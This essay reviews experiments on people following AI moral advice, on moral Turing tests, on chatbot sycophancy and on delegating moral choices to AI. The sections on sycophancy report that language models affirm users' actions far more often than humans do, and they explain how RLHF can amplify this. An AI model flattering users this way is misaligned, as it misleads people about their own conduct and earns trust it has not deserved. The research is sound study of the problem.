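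In defense of human oversight, some people do catch a machine's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied call workers who used a risk score to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. The Dane County judge also made fewer mistakes than would have resulted from following the score alone. The workers and the judge had other information about their cases and experience of making such decisions without a machine.

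This reply answers Green's first objection better than his second. It gives an agency a reason to keep experienced people in charge of decisions, but no reason to assume that anyone it assigns to approve an algorithm's output will do as well. The Dane County judge decided equally well without the score, so that trial supports keeping the judge more than it supports adding the algorithm.

Another defence of oversight is that it gives people an official who can explain a decision and hear an appeal, even if officials miss many of the program's mistakes. But this helps only if the official has time to read the file. The AI Act requires overseers to have the necessary authority, training and support, but doesn't specify how much time they should have for each case.

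## Following AI moral advice while professing distrust

People who distrust AI often follow its moral advice anyway. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) describes a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. They still tended to move their own judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological.

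These two findings are compatible, because people who trust AI less than humans should give its advice less weight but not necessarily ignore it. Their behaviour would conflict with their stated attitude if they followed an AI as much as an adviser they trusted more, or kept following it after learning that it was unreliable. Several experiments have tested for one or the other.

### Trusting a machine's ability but not its morals

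The apparent conflict comes partly from treating trust as a single attitude. In *Capable but Amoral?*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) had 428 people play drone operators in a computer simulation. In one version, toxic gas was spreading from a chemical factory, and the drone could take gas masks to only one of three places. For example, participants might choose between an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87, and a 48% chance of saving 92. The first option is the most likely to succeed but saves only about 28 people on average, compared with about 44 for each of the others. In the other version, participants chose where to shoot down a terrorist's drone, knowing that this might kill people nearby.

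Participants had 30 seconds for each decision. They made four with a human expert and four with an AI, and the researchers kept the quality of the advice the same. Some participants only received a recommendation from the expert or AI, while others could veto the option it chose. This made no significant difference to how often participants went along with the expert or AI.

Participants rated the AI lower than the human for moral trust (4.46 against 5.00) but higher for capability (5.66 against 5.15) and slightly higher for trust overall. Many thought words such as "sincere" didn't apply to a machine. On average, about 121 people marked each moral item as not fitting the AI, compared with about 45 for the human. The moral trust scores leave these answers out, so they may understate how differently people saw the two experts.

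In the first two rounds, participants followed the AI and the human about equally often. They followed the AI in 61% of cases and the human in 54% in the third round, and the figures were 62% and 57% in the fourth. These results support Tolmeijer and colleagues' conclusion that people accepted the AI's advice more often, but only for the later rounds. Over all four rounds, participants followed the AI in an average of 54% of cases and the human in 53%. The second-round results also seem to contain an error, because the reported six-point gap is too large for the reported p-value of 0.454.

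The study also had no group that decided without advice. With three options, many participants would have picked the recommended one anyway, so these percentages don't show how many people the advice influenced.

Even so, participants thought the AI was less moral than the human, but they didn't follow its advice any less. Following it may have been sensible, because the task required comparing probabilities quickly and they thought the AI was better at that.

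Even beliefs about capability don't always affect what people do. In a comparison summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, participants from OECD countries, most of which are wealthy, thought the AI was more capable than the human expert, while participants from India thought the opposite. Yet neither group showed much preference for one expert's advice over the other's.

### Advice from an algorithm modelled on criminals

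If people follow AI advice because they think the AI is competent, they should stop when they have reason to doubt its competence. In *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) tested this in three experiments with 1,593 Americans. Each participant imagined having to choose between a friend and a stranger. In one story, a recruiter thought the stranger was better suited to a job but felt an obligation to hire her friend. In the others, a prosecutor chose whose firm to raid, and a health official chose who would get the next place on the list for a donated kidney.

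Participants then saw randomly assigned advice from an adviser, who said either that favouring the friend was ethically acceptable or that it was unacceptable. The story made clear that nobody would ever find out whether the decision-maker had followed the advice. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that they would choose the stranger, and the researchers counted a rating below 50 as a decision for the friend.

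The experiments differed in the source of the advice. In the first, it came from an impartial human or from an algorithm that imitated impartial humans. In the second, participants read that nobody knew what the algorithm's advice was based on. In the third, the algorithm imitated the moral judgements of convicted criminals, and another group received advice from a convicted criminal.

| Adviser | Chose the friend when told this was acceptable | Chose the friend when told this was unacceptable | Difference (percentage points) |
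|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial human | 43% | 23% | 20 |
| Algorithm imitating impartial humans | 34% | 20% | 14 |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 32% | 21% | 11 |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 36% | 15% | 21 |
| Convicted criminal | 27% | 28% | −1 |

Participants ignored the criminal's advice, but when advice came from an algorithm that imitated criminals, they followed it about as much as they followed an impartial human's. Krügel and colleagues consider this overtrust. They doubt that people who disregard information about how an AI works will protect anyone from its mistakes by supervising it.

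The researchers told participants only whose judgements the algorithm imitated, not that its advice was bad. Some participants may have assumed that nobody would offer such an algorithm for ethical advice unless it worked. Others may have thought that criminals know right from wrong as well as anyone, even if they don't act on it. But if so, the criminal's own advice should have influenced people too.

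That comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the criminal or the algorithm. They recruited the criminal's group later. About 63% of that group were men, compared with 40% of those advised by the algorithm. Adjusting for sex, age and several attitudes barely changed the result, but the groups may have differed in ways that nobody measured.

### ChatGPT and the footbridge

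The algorithm in those experiments was fictional. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, the same team asked it, in several wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes answered for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), they showed these answers to people who then judged a trolley dilemma. In the footbridge case, 63% approved of pushing a stranger off the bridge after reading ChatGPT's advice in favour, compared with 25% after reading its advice against. When the researchers attributed the advice to a "moral advisor" instead of ChatGPT, the figures were 72% and 17%.

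ChatGPT's influence could come from the arguments it gave for its verdicts. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested this in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) by giving half the participants the verdict without the arguments. They analysed answers from 1,269 people, collected in May 2023. The work appeared in a journal in 2026 as *Justification optional*.

| Who gave the advice | Arguments | Approved of the push when advised to push | Approved of the push when advised not to | Difference (percentage points) |
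|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 |

A verdict influenced people as much without arguments as with them. Most people normally reject the push, but at least 70% approved of it in every group whose adviser recommended it.

The study's design may have exaggerated the effect. Krügel and colleagues analysed only participants who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. People who paid no attention to the advice were probably more likely to fail this test, and removing them would make the advice look more influential than it was. Participants also read the advice before giving any answer of their own, so some may not have had a settled view for the advice to change.

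Participants who had followed the advice also rated the adviser's moral authority and the plausibility of the advice on scales from 0 to 6. When the advice came with arguments, they rated ChatGPT's authority lower than the moral adviser's (2.79 against 3.19), but found the same advice more plausible when it came from ChatGPT (4.31 against 3.79). Krügel and colleagues suggest that people rationalised their choice afterwards. Those who have followed a chatbot can't easily justify this by its authority, so they may persuade themselves that its advice made sense.

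This would explain how people can follow an adviser they don't respect, but the ratings have another possible explanation. People who think little of ChatGPT may follow it only when its advice already seems right to them. Its followers would then include more people who found the advice plausible from the start, without anyone having rationalised anything.

### Whether people notice the influence

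People may say that they distrust AI advice and sincerely believe that they ignored it. According to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, 80% of participants in the 2023 experiment said that the advice had not influenced them. Most of them could have been right. The push was approved by 63% of those whom ChatGPT advised to push and 25% of those it advised not to. If 44% would have approved without any advice, either kind of advice need only have changed the answers of 19 in every 100 people. The other 81 might have answered the same way regardless.

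An account of the experiment from the University of Southern Denmark provides better evidence. The researchers asked participants what they would have judged without the advice, and the answers still differed according to which advice they had read. The advice was assigned at random, so without it the groups should have judged about the same. Many participants must therefore have been wrong about what they would have thought, though the result doesn't show which ones.

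The friend-or-stranger experiments provide less evidence of self-deception than Krügel and colleagues suggest. Between 21% and 26% of participants said they would have judged differently without the advice, while 51% to 60% thought most others would have. The decisions in the table imply that the algorithms' advice changed the choices of at least 6 to 11 in every 100 people on average. The true share could be higher, because some people may have reacted against the advice and offset those who followed it. But these figures don't show that participants underestimated the advice's influence on themselves, and participants may have overestimated its influence on others.

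### Trust in AI or the pull of any advice

Several studies suggest that human advisers influence people's moral decisions about as much as AI advisers do. In a 2026 dissertation, Wolff found no meaningful difference between the two across four studies. One of these avoided a weakness of the ChatGPT experiments by having participants decide both before and after receiving advice. Participants were much less likely to keep their first decision if the advice opposed it, especially for utilitarian decisions in sacrificial dilemmas and for everyday decisions in general.

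People rarely have to decide whether to kill a stranger, so everyday decisions are a better guide to how they might use a chatbot. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) studied small conflicts between self-interest and helping others, such as whether to offer a partner the last slice of pizza. In their first study, all participants read advice written by a language model, but some thought it came from a human philosopher. Participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy than the AI, but the advice was equally persuasive whichever source they believed it came from.

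In the second study, participants interacted with a real language model. The researchers had modified it to first give some people appropriate advice and others irrelevant or unsuitable advice. Neither the quality of this early advice nor the model's perceived trustworthiness affected how much its later advice persuaded participants.

In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) likewise found, across two studies with 1,925 people in total, that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions in much the same way as an expert's. People with a greater fear of making the wrong decision were more easily influenced by both the expert and the AI, regardless of how much they trusted AI.

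Distrust may still make a difference. In the first friend-or-stranger experiment, the human's advice moved ratings by 16 points out of 100 and the algorithm's by about 13. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate was so imprecise that the human's advice could plausibly have moved ratings by up to 13 points more than the algorithm's, or by up to seven points less.

The human adviser also had more influence than ChatGPT in the 2023 footbridge experiment (55 percentage points against 38) and in both halves of the later one (57 against 43 with arguments, 59 against 54 without). In the later study, Krügel and colleagues tested for differences separately among people advised to push and people advised not to, which makes a difference in total influence harder to detect. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the 14-point gap for advice with arguments is borderline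 statistically significant. People may therefore give AI advice slightly less weight than human advice, consistent with their lower trust in it, but most of its influence seems to come from receiving advice, whatever its source.

### Why advice moves people

One possible explanation is anchoring, in which seeing an answer pulls a person's own answer towards it, regardless of its source. But anchoring can't explain why participants ignored the convicted criminal's advice after reading it. In their third study, Landes and colleagues had a language model support its recommendations with good reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, which anchoring can explain, but absurd reasons seemed to make the advice less persuasive. An anchor should work whatever reasons come with it, so participants were apparently judging the advice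 to some extent.

Conformity, meaning agreeing with others to gain approval or avoid standing out, also seems unlikely to be the main cause. Participants in the friend-or-stranger experiments knew that nobody in the story would learn whether they had followed the advice, and few people are likely to want an algorithm's approval. But the researchers could see their answers, and some participants may have assumed they were expected to use the advice they were given.

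Krügel and colleagues favour a third explanation, that moral dilemmas are unpleasant and advice offers an easy way out. A person who wants to stop agonising needs only a respectable answer, even if no argument comes with it. This fits the influence of advice given without reasons, and Ikeda's finding about people who fear making the wrong decision. It can also explain why the criminal had no influence, since his approval would give a worried recruiter little comfort. But none of these experiments measured whether people felt relieved after following advice. The explanation is also hard to refute, because it fits both the algorithm's influence and the criminal's lack of it.

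People may also follow advice because they are unsure what is right and treat the advice as evidence. In the drone simulation described in the previous section, participants changed their answer more often when they had been unsure at first, although that question was factual. Ikeda found that advice did not easily change some moral decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. People who feel strong disgust or anger at an option may have little doubt about their decision, which would leave advice with less influence. Wolff found that participants changed their minds more often if they thought the advice was helpful, though they may have called it helpful because they had already decided to follow it.

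Relief and uncertainty are hard to tell apart because both should make advice more influential in difficult cases. But someone who wants the right answer should care how good the adviser is, while someone who wants relief may not. Participants seemed to care about the quality of human advisers, since they ignored the criminal. They cared much less about what an algorithm had learned from or how well a language model had performed earlier. They may have wanted the right answer but failed to spot a bad adviser because they didn't know what such facts implied about a machine's advice.

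An experimenter could test whether people follow AI advice to escape responsibility for a hard choice or because they are unsure of the right answer. The experimenter could offer some participants another way to escape responsibility, such as letting a colleague take over the case after they record their own opinion. The advice should influence these participants less than the others if people follow it to escape responsibility, and about as much if they are looking for the right answer.

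### When moving towards advice is reasonable

Landes and colleagues distinguish deferring to an adviser, which Hills objected to in moral matters, from judging the adviser's reasons for oneself. They accept that deference is often sensible, but consider it especially inappropriate with language models, because these produce likely sequences of words without concern for truth or other values. That lack of concern doesn't matter if a person follows a model's reasons because she finds them convincing, since she is relying on her own judgement.

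This argument overstates the importance of the model's lack of concern for truth. People rightly believe an accurate thermometer, which has no such concern either. Whether a person should defer to a language model depends more on how reliable its moral verdicts are and how much her own moral understanding matters.

The finding that giving reasons makes advice only a little more persuasive is also weaker evidence of deference than it seems. A man told to leave the last slice of pizza for his partner can easily think of the reason himself, and he may change his mind because of that reason rather than out of deference to the adviser.

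For bare verdicts, a simple model shows how far someone should move. Suppose a recruiter rates how acceptable it is to hire her friend at 60 out of 100, and an adviser rates it at 30. Treat both numbers as imperfect estimates of the rating she would give if she knew all the facts and had thought the matter through. If their errors are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, her best new rating is:

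new rating = own rating + w × (adviser's rating − own rating)

Here w = own error variance ÷ (own error variance + adviser's error variance), where error variance is the average of a person's squared errors. If she and the adviser are equally reliable, w is one half and she should move to 45. If the adviser's error variance is twice hers, w is one third and she should move to 50. If it is four times hers, she should move to 54.

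An adviser with twice her error variance should therefore still move her two thirds as far as an equally reliable one would, 10 points instead of 15. In the friend-or-stranger experiments, typical answers fell within about 32 points of the average, so a five-point difference would be easy to miss. Participants who said they trusted AI less may have followed it slightly less, as they should have, but by too little for the researchers to detect.

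Under the model, she should also ignore some advice. If an adviser holds values that she would reject even after careful thought, its rating isn't an estimate of her considered view, however consistently it applies those values. Its errors may also not be independent of hers. If a chatbot tends to repeat the user's opinion, its agreement is almost no evidence that she is right. And if the verdict depends on incidental wording, as ChatGPT's did in December 2022, the advice is close to a coin toss and w should be close to zero. Participants in the footbridge experiments saw only one answer each, so they couldn't tell that the advice was inconsistent. By 2025, according to Krügel and colleagues, ChatGPT reliably recognised the trolley problem and declined to recommend either option, but models may still give inconsistent advice about less famous dilemmas.

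Moving towards an AI's advice while claiming to distrust it is therefore not a bias in itself. The more serious problem is that evidence about the AI's reliability hardly changes how far people move, which fails one of the checks described earlier. This matters less when people can judge the advice in other ways. If a language model has given bad advice before but now offers a sensible argument, a user can assess the argument and reasonably ignore the model's past. In the friend-or-stranger experiments, the algorithm gave no arguments, so participants had almost nothing to judge its advice by except information about where its judgements came from, and they made little use of that information.

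## Trusting advice because it is well written or agreeable

People who can't check moral advice can still see how well it is written and whether it takes their side. Clear writing from a human adviser is often a useful sign of careful thought, because few people can clearly explain a choice they haven't thought through. It is a weaker sign from a language model, which can argue fluently for opposite answers, as ChatGPT did about the footbridge case in 2022.

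Developers also train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. If readers give high ratings both to good advice and to advice that only sounds good, a model can raise its ratings just by improving its wording. Its writing is then like the polished interface in Jacovi and colleagues' example, which would win a user's trust even if the program behind it got worse.

### Blind comparisons with human advisers

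In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 286 American adults read ten pairs of short explanations of why an act was or wasn't wrong. Some acts harmed someone, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, while others only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one explanation in each pair, and the other was the best of those written by 68 students on an introductory philosophy course. Participants didn't know that AI was involved, and only seven guessed.

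For each pair, participants said which explanation or writer was better on ten qualities, or that they had no preference. They rated GPT-4 as more intelligent, rational, fair, virtuous and trustworthy and as a better person, and they agreed with it more. Their ratings for compassion, emotion and bias did not differ significantly. GPT-4's lead on trustworthiness was statistically significant but modest. Across the ten pairs, the average participant chose GPT-4 as more trustworthy only about 1.5 more times than they chose the student, compared with about three more times for intelligence.

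The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one explanation in each pair and asked participants to identify it. Participants were right 71% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About 70% mentioned word choice as a difference, and as many mentioned length. GPT-4's explanations averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'. Some participants may also have assumed that the computer had written the better explanation.

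The same people who had preferred the AI's advice without knowing its source said they were fairly unwilling to ask an AI for moral advice, with an average of 2.38 on a five-point scale.

An expert is a more demanding comparison than a student. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which a philosopher answers readers' moral questions. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

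### What a higher rating shows

These ratings don't prove that the models have better moral judgement. In the robbery case, both the student and GPT-4 said the act was wrong, so participants could only compare their explanations. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man to feed his addiction, while GPT-4 mentioned the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. GPT-4's answer sounds more like a textbook, but both answers show an understanding that armed robbery is wrong. The test would have been harder if the writers had disagreed, or if a tempting answer had been mistaken.

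Readers may also have taken the style as a sign of intelligence. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* suggests that sophisticated language may have this effect in moral Turing tests. Aharoni and colleagues recommend matching the length of the explanations more closely in future studies. An experimenter could also rewrite the student's reasons in GPT-4's style and GPT-4's reasons in the student's style. If the ratings followed the style, readers would have been judging mostly the writing.

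Another problem with ratings is that readers judge answers to difficult dilemmas by their own values. If most readers share a prejudice, they may give high ratings to advice that respects it and low ratings to a philosopher who tells them something true but unwelcome.

The ratings are still some evidence of quality. Readers didn't know which answers came from a machine, so a liking for AI can't explain their preference. They could also judge the reasons themselves, and readers can often tell when advice about a family quarrel overlooks a child's interests. If GPT-4o had regularly missed the point of the letters, it would probably not have matched a professional. The results therefore fit Zhu and Lazar's finding that models are good at listing relevant considerations. They are much weaker evidence that a model would give the same verdict on a reworded letter.

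### How often chatbots take the user's side

A model can also gain approval through sycophancy, by flattering people or telling them they are right regardless of whether they are. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models affirmed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than humans did.

One of the study's three collections of text contained 3,027 requests for personal advice, with human replies mostly from Reddit. Humans affirmed the user in 39% of these cases, and the models' average was 48% higher, which appears to mean percentage points because the published chart labels each model with its difference from the human 39%. If so, the models affirmed users about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as humans. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting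 your relationships* describes a model as "49 percent more likely" than a human to affirm the user, which would then understate the gap.

These rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which the typical model gave to 885 of the 3,027 requests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title reports that when the researchers included the other replies, models still affirmed users much more than humans did.

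Another collection contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The last collection contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work. The models affirmed 47% of the acts they took a clear position on.

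The 51% figure is hard to interpret. The researchers selected only cases in which the community had condemned the poster, so the human figure was 0% by design, and any disagreement with the community counted as siding with the poster. The models also had to choose between two verdicts, so a model that chose at random would have sided with the poster half the time. To distinguish flattery from poor judgement, we would need to know how often the models condemned posters whom the community had cleared. However, the forced choice doesn't explain the result, because the models still affirmed the poster in 56% of cases when they could answer freely.

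The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Three experiments on the effects of agreement

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticised research on sycophancy for not evaluating how people perceive it. Cheng and colleagues evaluated these perceptions in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans.

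In Studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from the Reddit forum. In each conflict, forum members had blamed the person who posted, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either affirmed their actions or said they were in the wrong. Study 2a also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and Study 2b varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. In Study 3, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

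The table shows the estimated effect of an affirming reply compared with a disapproving one. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| | Study 2a (804 people) | Study 2b (801 people) | Study 3 (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
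| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The measure of willingness to repair the conflict combined three items, about apologising, doing something to make things better, and changing oneself. Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one.

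The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts. The published percentages imply that participants' average willingness to repair the conflict was about 4.4, slightly above the middle of the scale, even after they talked to the affirming chatbot. People probably know more about their own conflicts than about invented ones, so one conversation may change their minds less, though a change of mind about a real conflict may matter more.

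A warm tone didn't significantly change how much the replies affected people's judgements of the conflict. But making a model warmer can change what it says. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* tested this by asking original and warmer versions of models the same questions, with and without a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. The warmer versions could be more likely to agree with the user's wrong answer.

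As in the studies of deference, people's stated distrust of AI did little to reduce its influence on them. Participants in Study 2b trusted a reply less when it was labelled as written by an AI, especially on morals (by 1.09 points), but the label did not significantly change how they judged the conflict.

### Affirmed or condemned

None of these experiments included a neutral adviser. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. But without a neutral group, we can't tell how much of the effect came from flattery and how much from criticism. Suppose people's willingness to apologise would be 4.7 with no advice, 4.4 after flattery and 4.9 after criticism. The two chatbots' results would differ by 0.5, close to the difference in Study 3, but flattery would have caused only 0.3 of it.

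The disapproving chatbot in Study 3 was also a poor adviser. It was instructed to find the user's behaviour unjustified whatever the user had done, and participants may have noticed that it was unfair. If so, it could have been reasonable for them to trust it less than the affirming chatbot, though neither deserved much trust.

It is also unclear whether participants in Study 3 became worse judges of their conflicts, because nobody established who was in the right. Some may have owed an apology, while others may have been blaming themselves for setting a fair boundary. A chatbot that told everyone to apologise would score well on this measure even if that was bad advice for many people.

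Studies 2a and 2b provide better evidence on both points. GPT-4o wrote both replies in a similar style, and the disapproving one followed a human commenter's arguments. Participants rated the approving reply higher, even though it contradicted the community's verdict. Reddit users can be wrong, but if their verdicts are better than chance, participants trusted the worse advice more because it approved of their behavior. Their trust fails the self-interest check described earlier, although they were only imagining that the approval was for them.

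### How approval can train a model to agree

Many developers train language models using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices and gives each answer a score. The developers then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score such answers highly, and the language model learns to produce them.

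Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed when this happens. In a simplified version of their model, answers to a user with a false belief either agree with it or correct it, and all answers of the same type get the same score. The effect of training is then:

odds of agreeing after training = odds of agreeing before × (q ÷ (1 − q))^β

q is the share of comparisons in which people prefer the agreeing answer, and β measures how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original model. Suppose the original model agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time and q is 60%.

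| Strength of training (β) | How often the model agrees with a false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 8 | 92% |

A slight preference among the raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. If raters preferred the correction in 60% of comparisons, the same training would make the model agree less. Moderately strong training would change little in a model that almost never agreed with false beliefs to begin with, because the model would produce few agreeing answers for training to favour.

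Answers of the same type get different scores, so a few answers that agree with the user and score very high can make a model more sycophantic when training is strong, even if corrections score higher on average. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement above correction, and that this predicted how the language models' behaviour would change.

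Cheng and colleagues' results suggest how training could keep rewarding agreeable replies after a model's release. Users rate agreeable replies more highly and want to return to the chatbot that gave them, so a company that trains on ratings or tries to increase use has a reason to keep it agreeable. But the study didn't train a model on its participants' ratings, and people paid to compare answers to a stranger's question may care less about flattery than the stranger would. Shapira and colleagues analysed false beliefs, which raters can sometimes check. Raters may find it harder to resist an agreeable answer to a moral question, such as whether a user treated her sister fairly, because they can't check it in the same way.

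Companies also have reasons to limit flattery. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after a public backlash over its sycophancy. Users can object to flattery when it is obvious, but participants in these experiments seldom seemed to notice it. In Study 3, similar shares of participants called the affirming chatbot (7%) and the disapproving one (8%) objective or unbiased without being asked.

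### How much disagreement is normal

Calling a chatbot too agreeable requires some idea of how agreeable it should be. Meng (2026), in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, accepted that the experiments showed a causal effect but questioned the researchers' interpretation. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's objection that highly rated online comments and expert responses may not reflect real social life, where "humans are also likely to behave sycophantically." A friend, for example, may be much gentler than a stranger on Reddit. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic, so fewer people might use it.

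In their reply, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an assistant and a neutral outside opinion. For their baseline, they chose people with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as neutral. They got similar results when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead, and left open whether friends would have agreed with the user more.

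Meng's objection about baselines applies to the claim that chatbots flatter people more than humans do, but not to the three experiments, which compared participants who received different replies. Even if friends turned out to be just as agreeable, that wouldn't make a chatbot's agreement reliable. Most people know that a friend tends to take their side, and they allow for it. The problem is greater when a user thinks she is getting an impartial opinion. In Study 2b, affirming replies had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective.

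Researchers could avoid choosing a baseline by having both people in a conflict describe it to the same chatbot. If two flatmates each ask whether the other should have cleaned the kitchen, and the chatbot tells both that they are right, its answer depends on who is asking. Researchers could detect this without knowing who was right or how often a human would have disagreed. The two accounts would have to contain the same facts, since an honest adviser could also side with both flatmates if each left out something important.

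### Confirmation and deference

Deferring to advice means moving towards the adviser's view, but when a chatbot agrees with people, their answer stays the same and only their confidence or their trust in the chatbot grows. An experiment that counts how many people change their decisions would miss this effect.

People can be right to become more confident when someone agrees with them. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that she treated her sister fairly. An impartial adviser would approve in 80% of cases where she had been fair and 20% of cases where she hadn't, so its approval should raise her confidence to 80%. A sycophantic chatbot would approve in 90% of cases where she had been fair and 50% of cases where she hadn't, so its approval should raise her confidence to only 64%. If she mistakes the chatbot for the impartial adviser, she will be 80% confident instead.

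The chatbot's disapproval, though rare, would be much more informative than its approval, because it would lower the chance that she had been fair from 50% to 17%. Yet Cheng and colleagues' participants gave lower ratings to advisers who disapproved, and a user who reacts this way may dismiss the chatbot when she has most reason to listen to it.

Approval can also make her trust the chatbot too much on other questions. If she is confident that she was fair, she can reasonably think better of an independent adviser who agrees, but a chatbot that would have agreed regardless hasn't shown any skill. She may later ask it about something she has no view on, such as whether to move her father into a care home, and defer to it because she thinks it was right about her sister.

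## Handing moral decisions to AI to escape responsibility

A woman who asks a chatbot whether to move her father into a care home may want to know what is right, but she may also want to avoid responsibility for the decision. Researchers call this second motive responsibility shifting, and have mostly studied it in people who hand a decision to another person. According to *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), people who can delegate a moral decision tend to act more selfishly, feel less guilty and receive less punishment. When the decision affects only others, they can care more about handing it off than about whether the delegate is qualified.

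Wanting to avoid a decision can also change what a person believes about the machine that would make it. A daughter deciding whether to move her father into a care home would be ashamed to toss a coin, but not to leave the choice to an expert. The more expert she thinks a chatbot is, the easier it is to let it decide. She has no record of its past advice about care homes, and people disagree about what good advice would be, so she can raise her opinion of it without meeting evidence against it. Behavioural economists use the term "moral wiggle room" for this kind of ambiguity, which lets people act in their own interest and still think well of themselves.

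She might also have good reasons for her high opinion of the machine. To tell the difference, an experimenter has to vary how burdensome the decision is while keeping the machine the same.

### A real choice between two charities

Hüholt and Szech tested this in two experiments with 5,639 participants. Each participant chose whether the researchers should donate, in the participant's name, $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, rated both charities among the best. As in the trolley problem, participants could help one child by doing nothing or step in to help several. The researchers carried out the decisions of about one participant in ten.

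Before choosing, participants could hand the decision to an AI or to another participant, depending on their group. The researchers told them nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was. Those who delegated would never learn which charity got the money.

In Study 1, 800 people took part, mostly students at a technical university in Germany. Of those who could delegate to an AI, 17% did so, compared with 6.75% of those who could delegate to a person. In Study 2, with more than 4,800 Germans and Americans, the figures were 27.8% and 18.32%. Reluctance to burden a stranger did not fully explain the difference. In a further experiment with 592 Americans, some read that the other participant had already chosen and would have nothing more to do, but this barely changed how many delegated to a person (11.6% against 11%). The share who delegated to the AI was still higher, at 18.6%.

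Most participants made the decision themselves, whether they could delegate it to a person or an AI. The human delegate was also a random participant with no special knowledge of charities, whereas the human in Bigman and Gray's surgery studies was a doctor. Someone can prefer an AI to a random stranger and still prefer a qualified person to an AI, so these results don't contradict the aversion that onlookers express. They do show that some people will hand a moral decision of their own to a machine they know nothing about.

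In Study 1, about 400 participants could delegate to each type of delegate, an AI or a person. Thirteen said they delegated to the AI to hand over responsibility, and 12 said the same about the person. But 30 said the AI would decide better, while only one said this about the person. Most of the additional people who delegated to the AI therefore gave a respectable reason. Their belief that it would decide better had little basis in fact, because the researchers had trained it to imitate participants who decided for themselves, the same people who could have served as the human delegate.

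### How real consequences changed behaviour and beliefs

In Study 2, some participants made a real decision and others only said whether they would delegate if the decision were real. The second group never had to choose a charity, so they had little responsibility to escape. Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 5 how well an AI can make moral decisions like this one and how much it can think and feel.

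| | Hypothetical decision | Real decision |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated to the AI | 25.92% | 29.74% |
| Delegated to the person | 20.67% | 15.93% |
| AI's moral capability, rated by people who could delegate to it | 2.63 | 2.81 |
| AI's moral capability, rated by people who could delegate to a person | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| AI's capacity to feel, rated by people who could delegate to it | 1.70 | 1.83 |
| AI's capacity to feel, rated by people who could delegate to a person | 1.65 | 1.71 |

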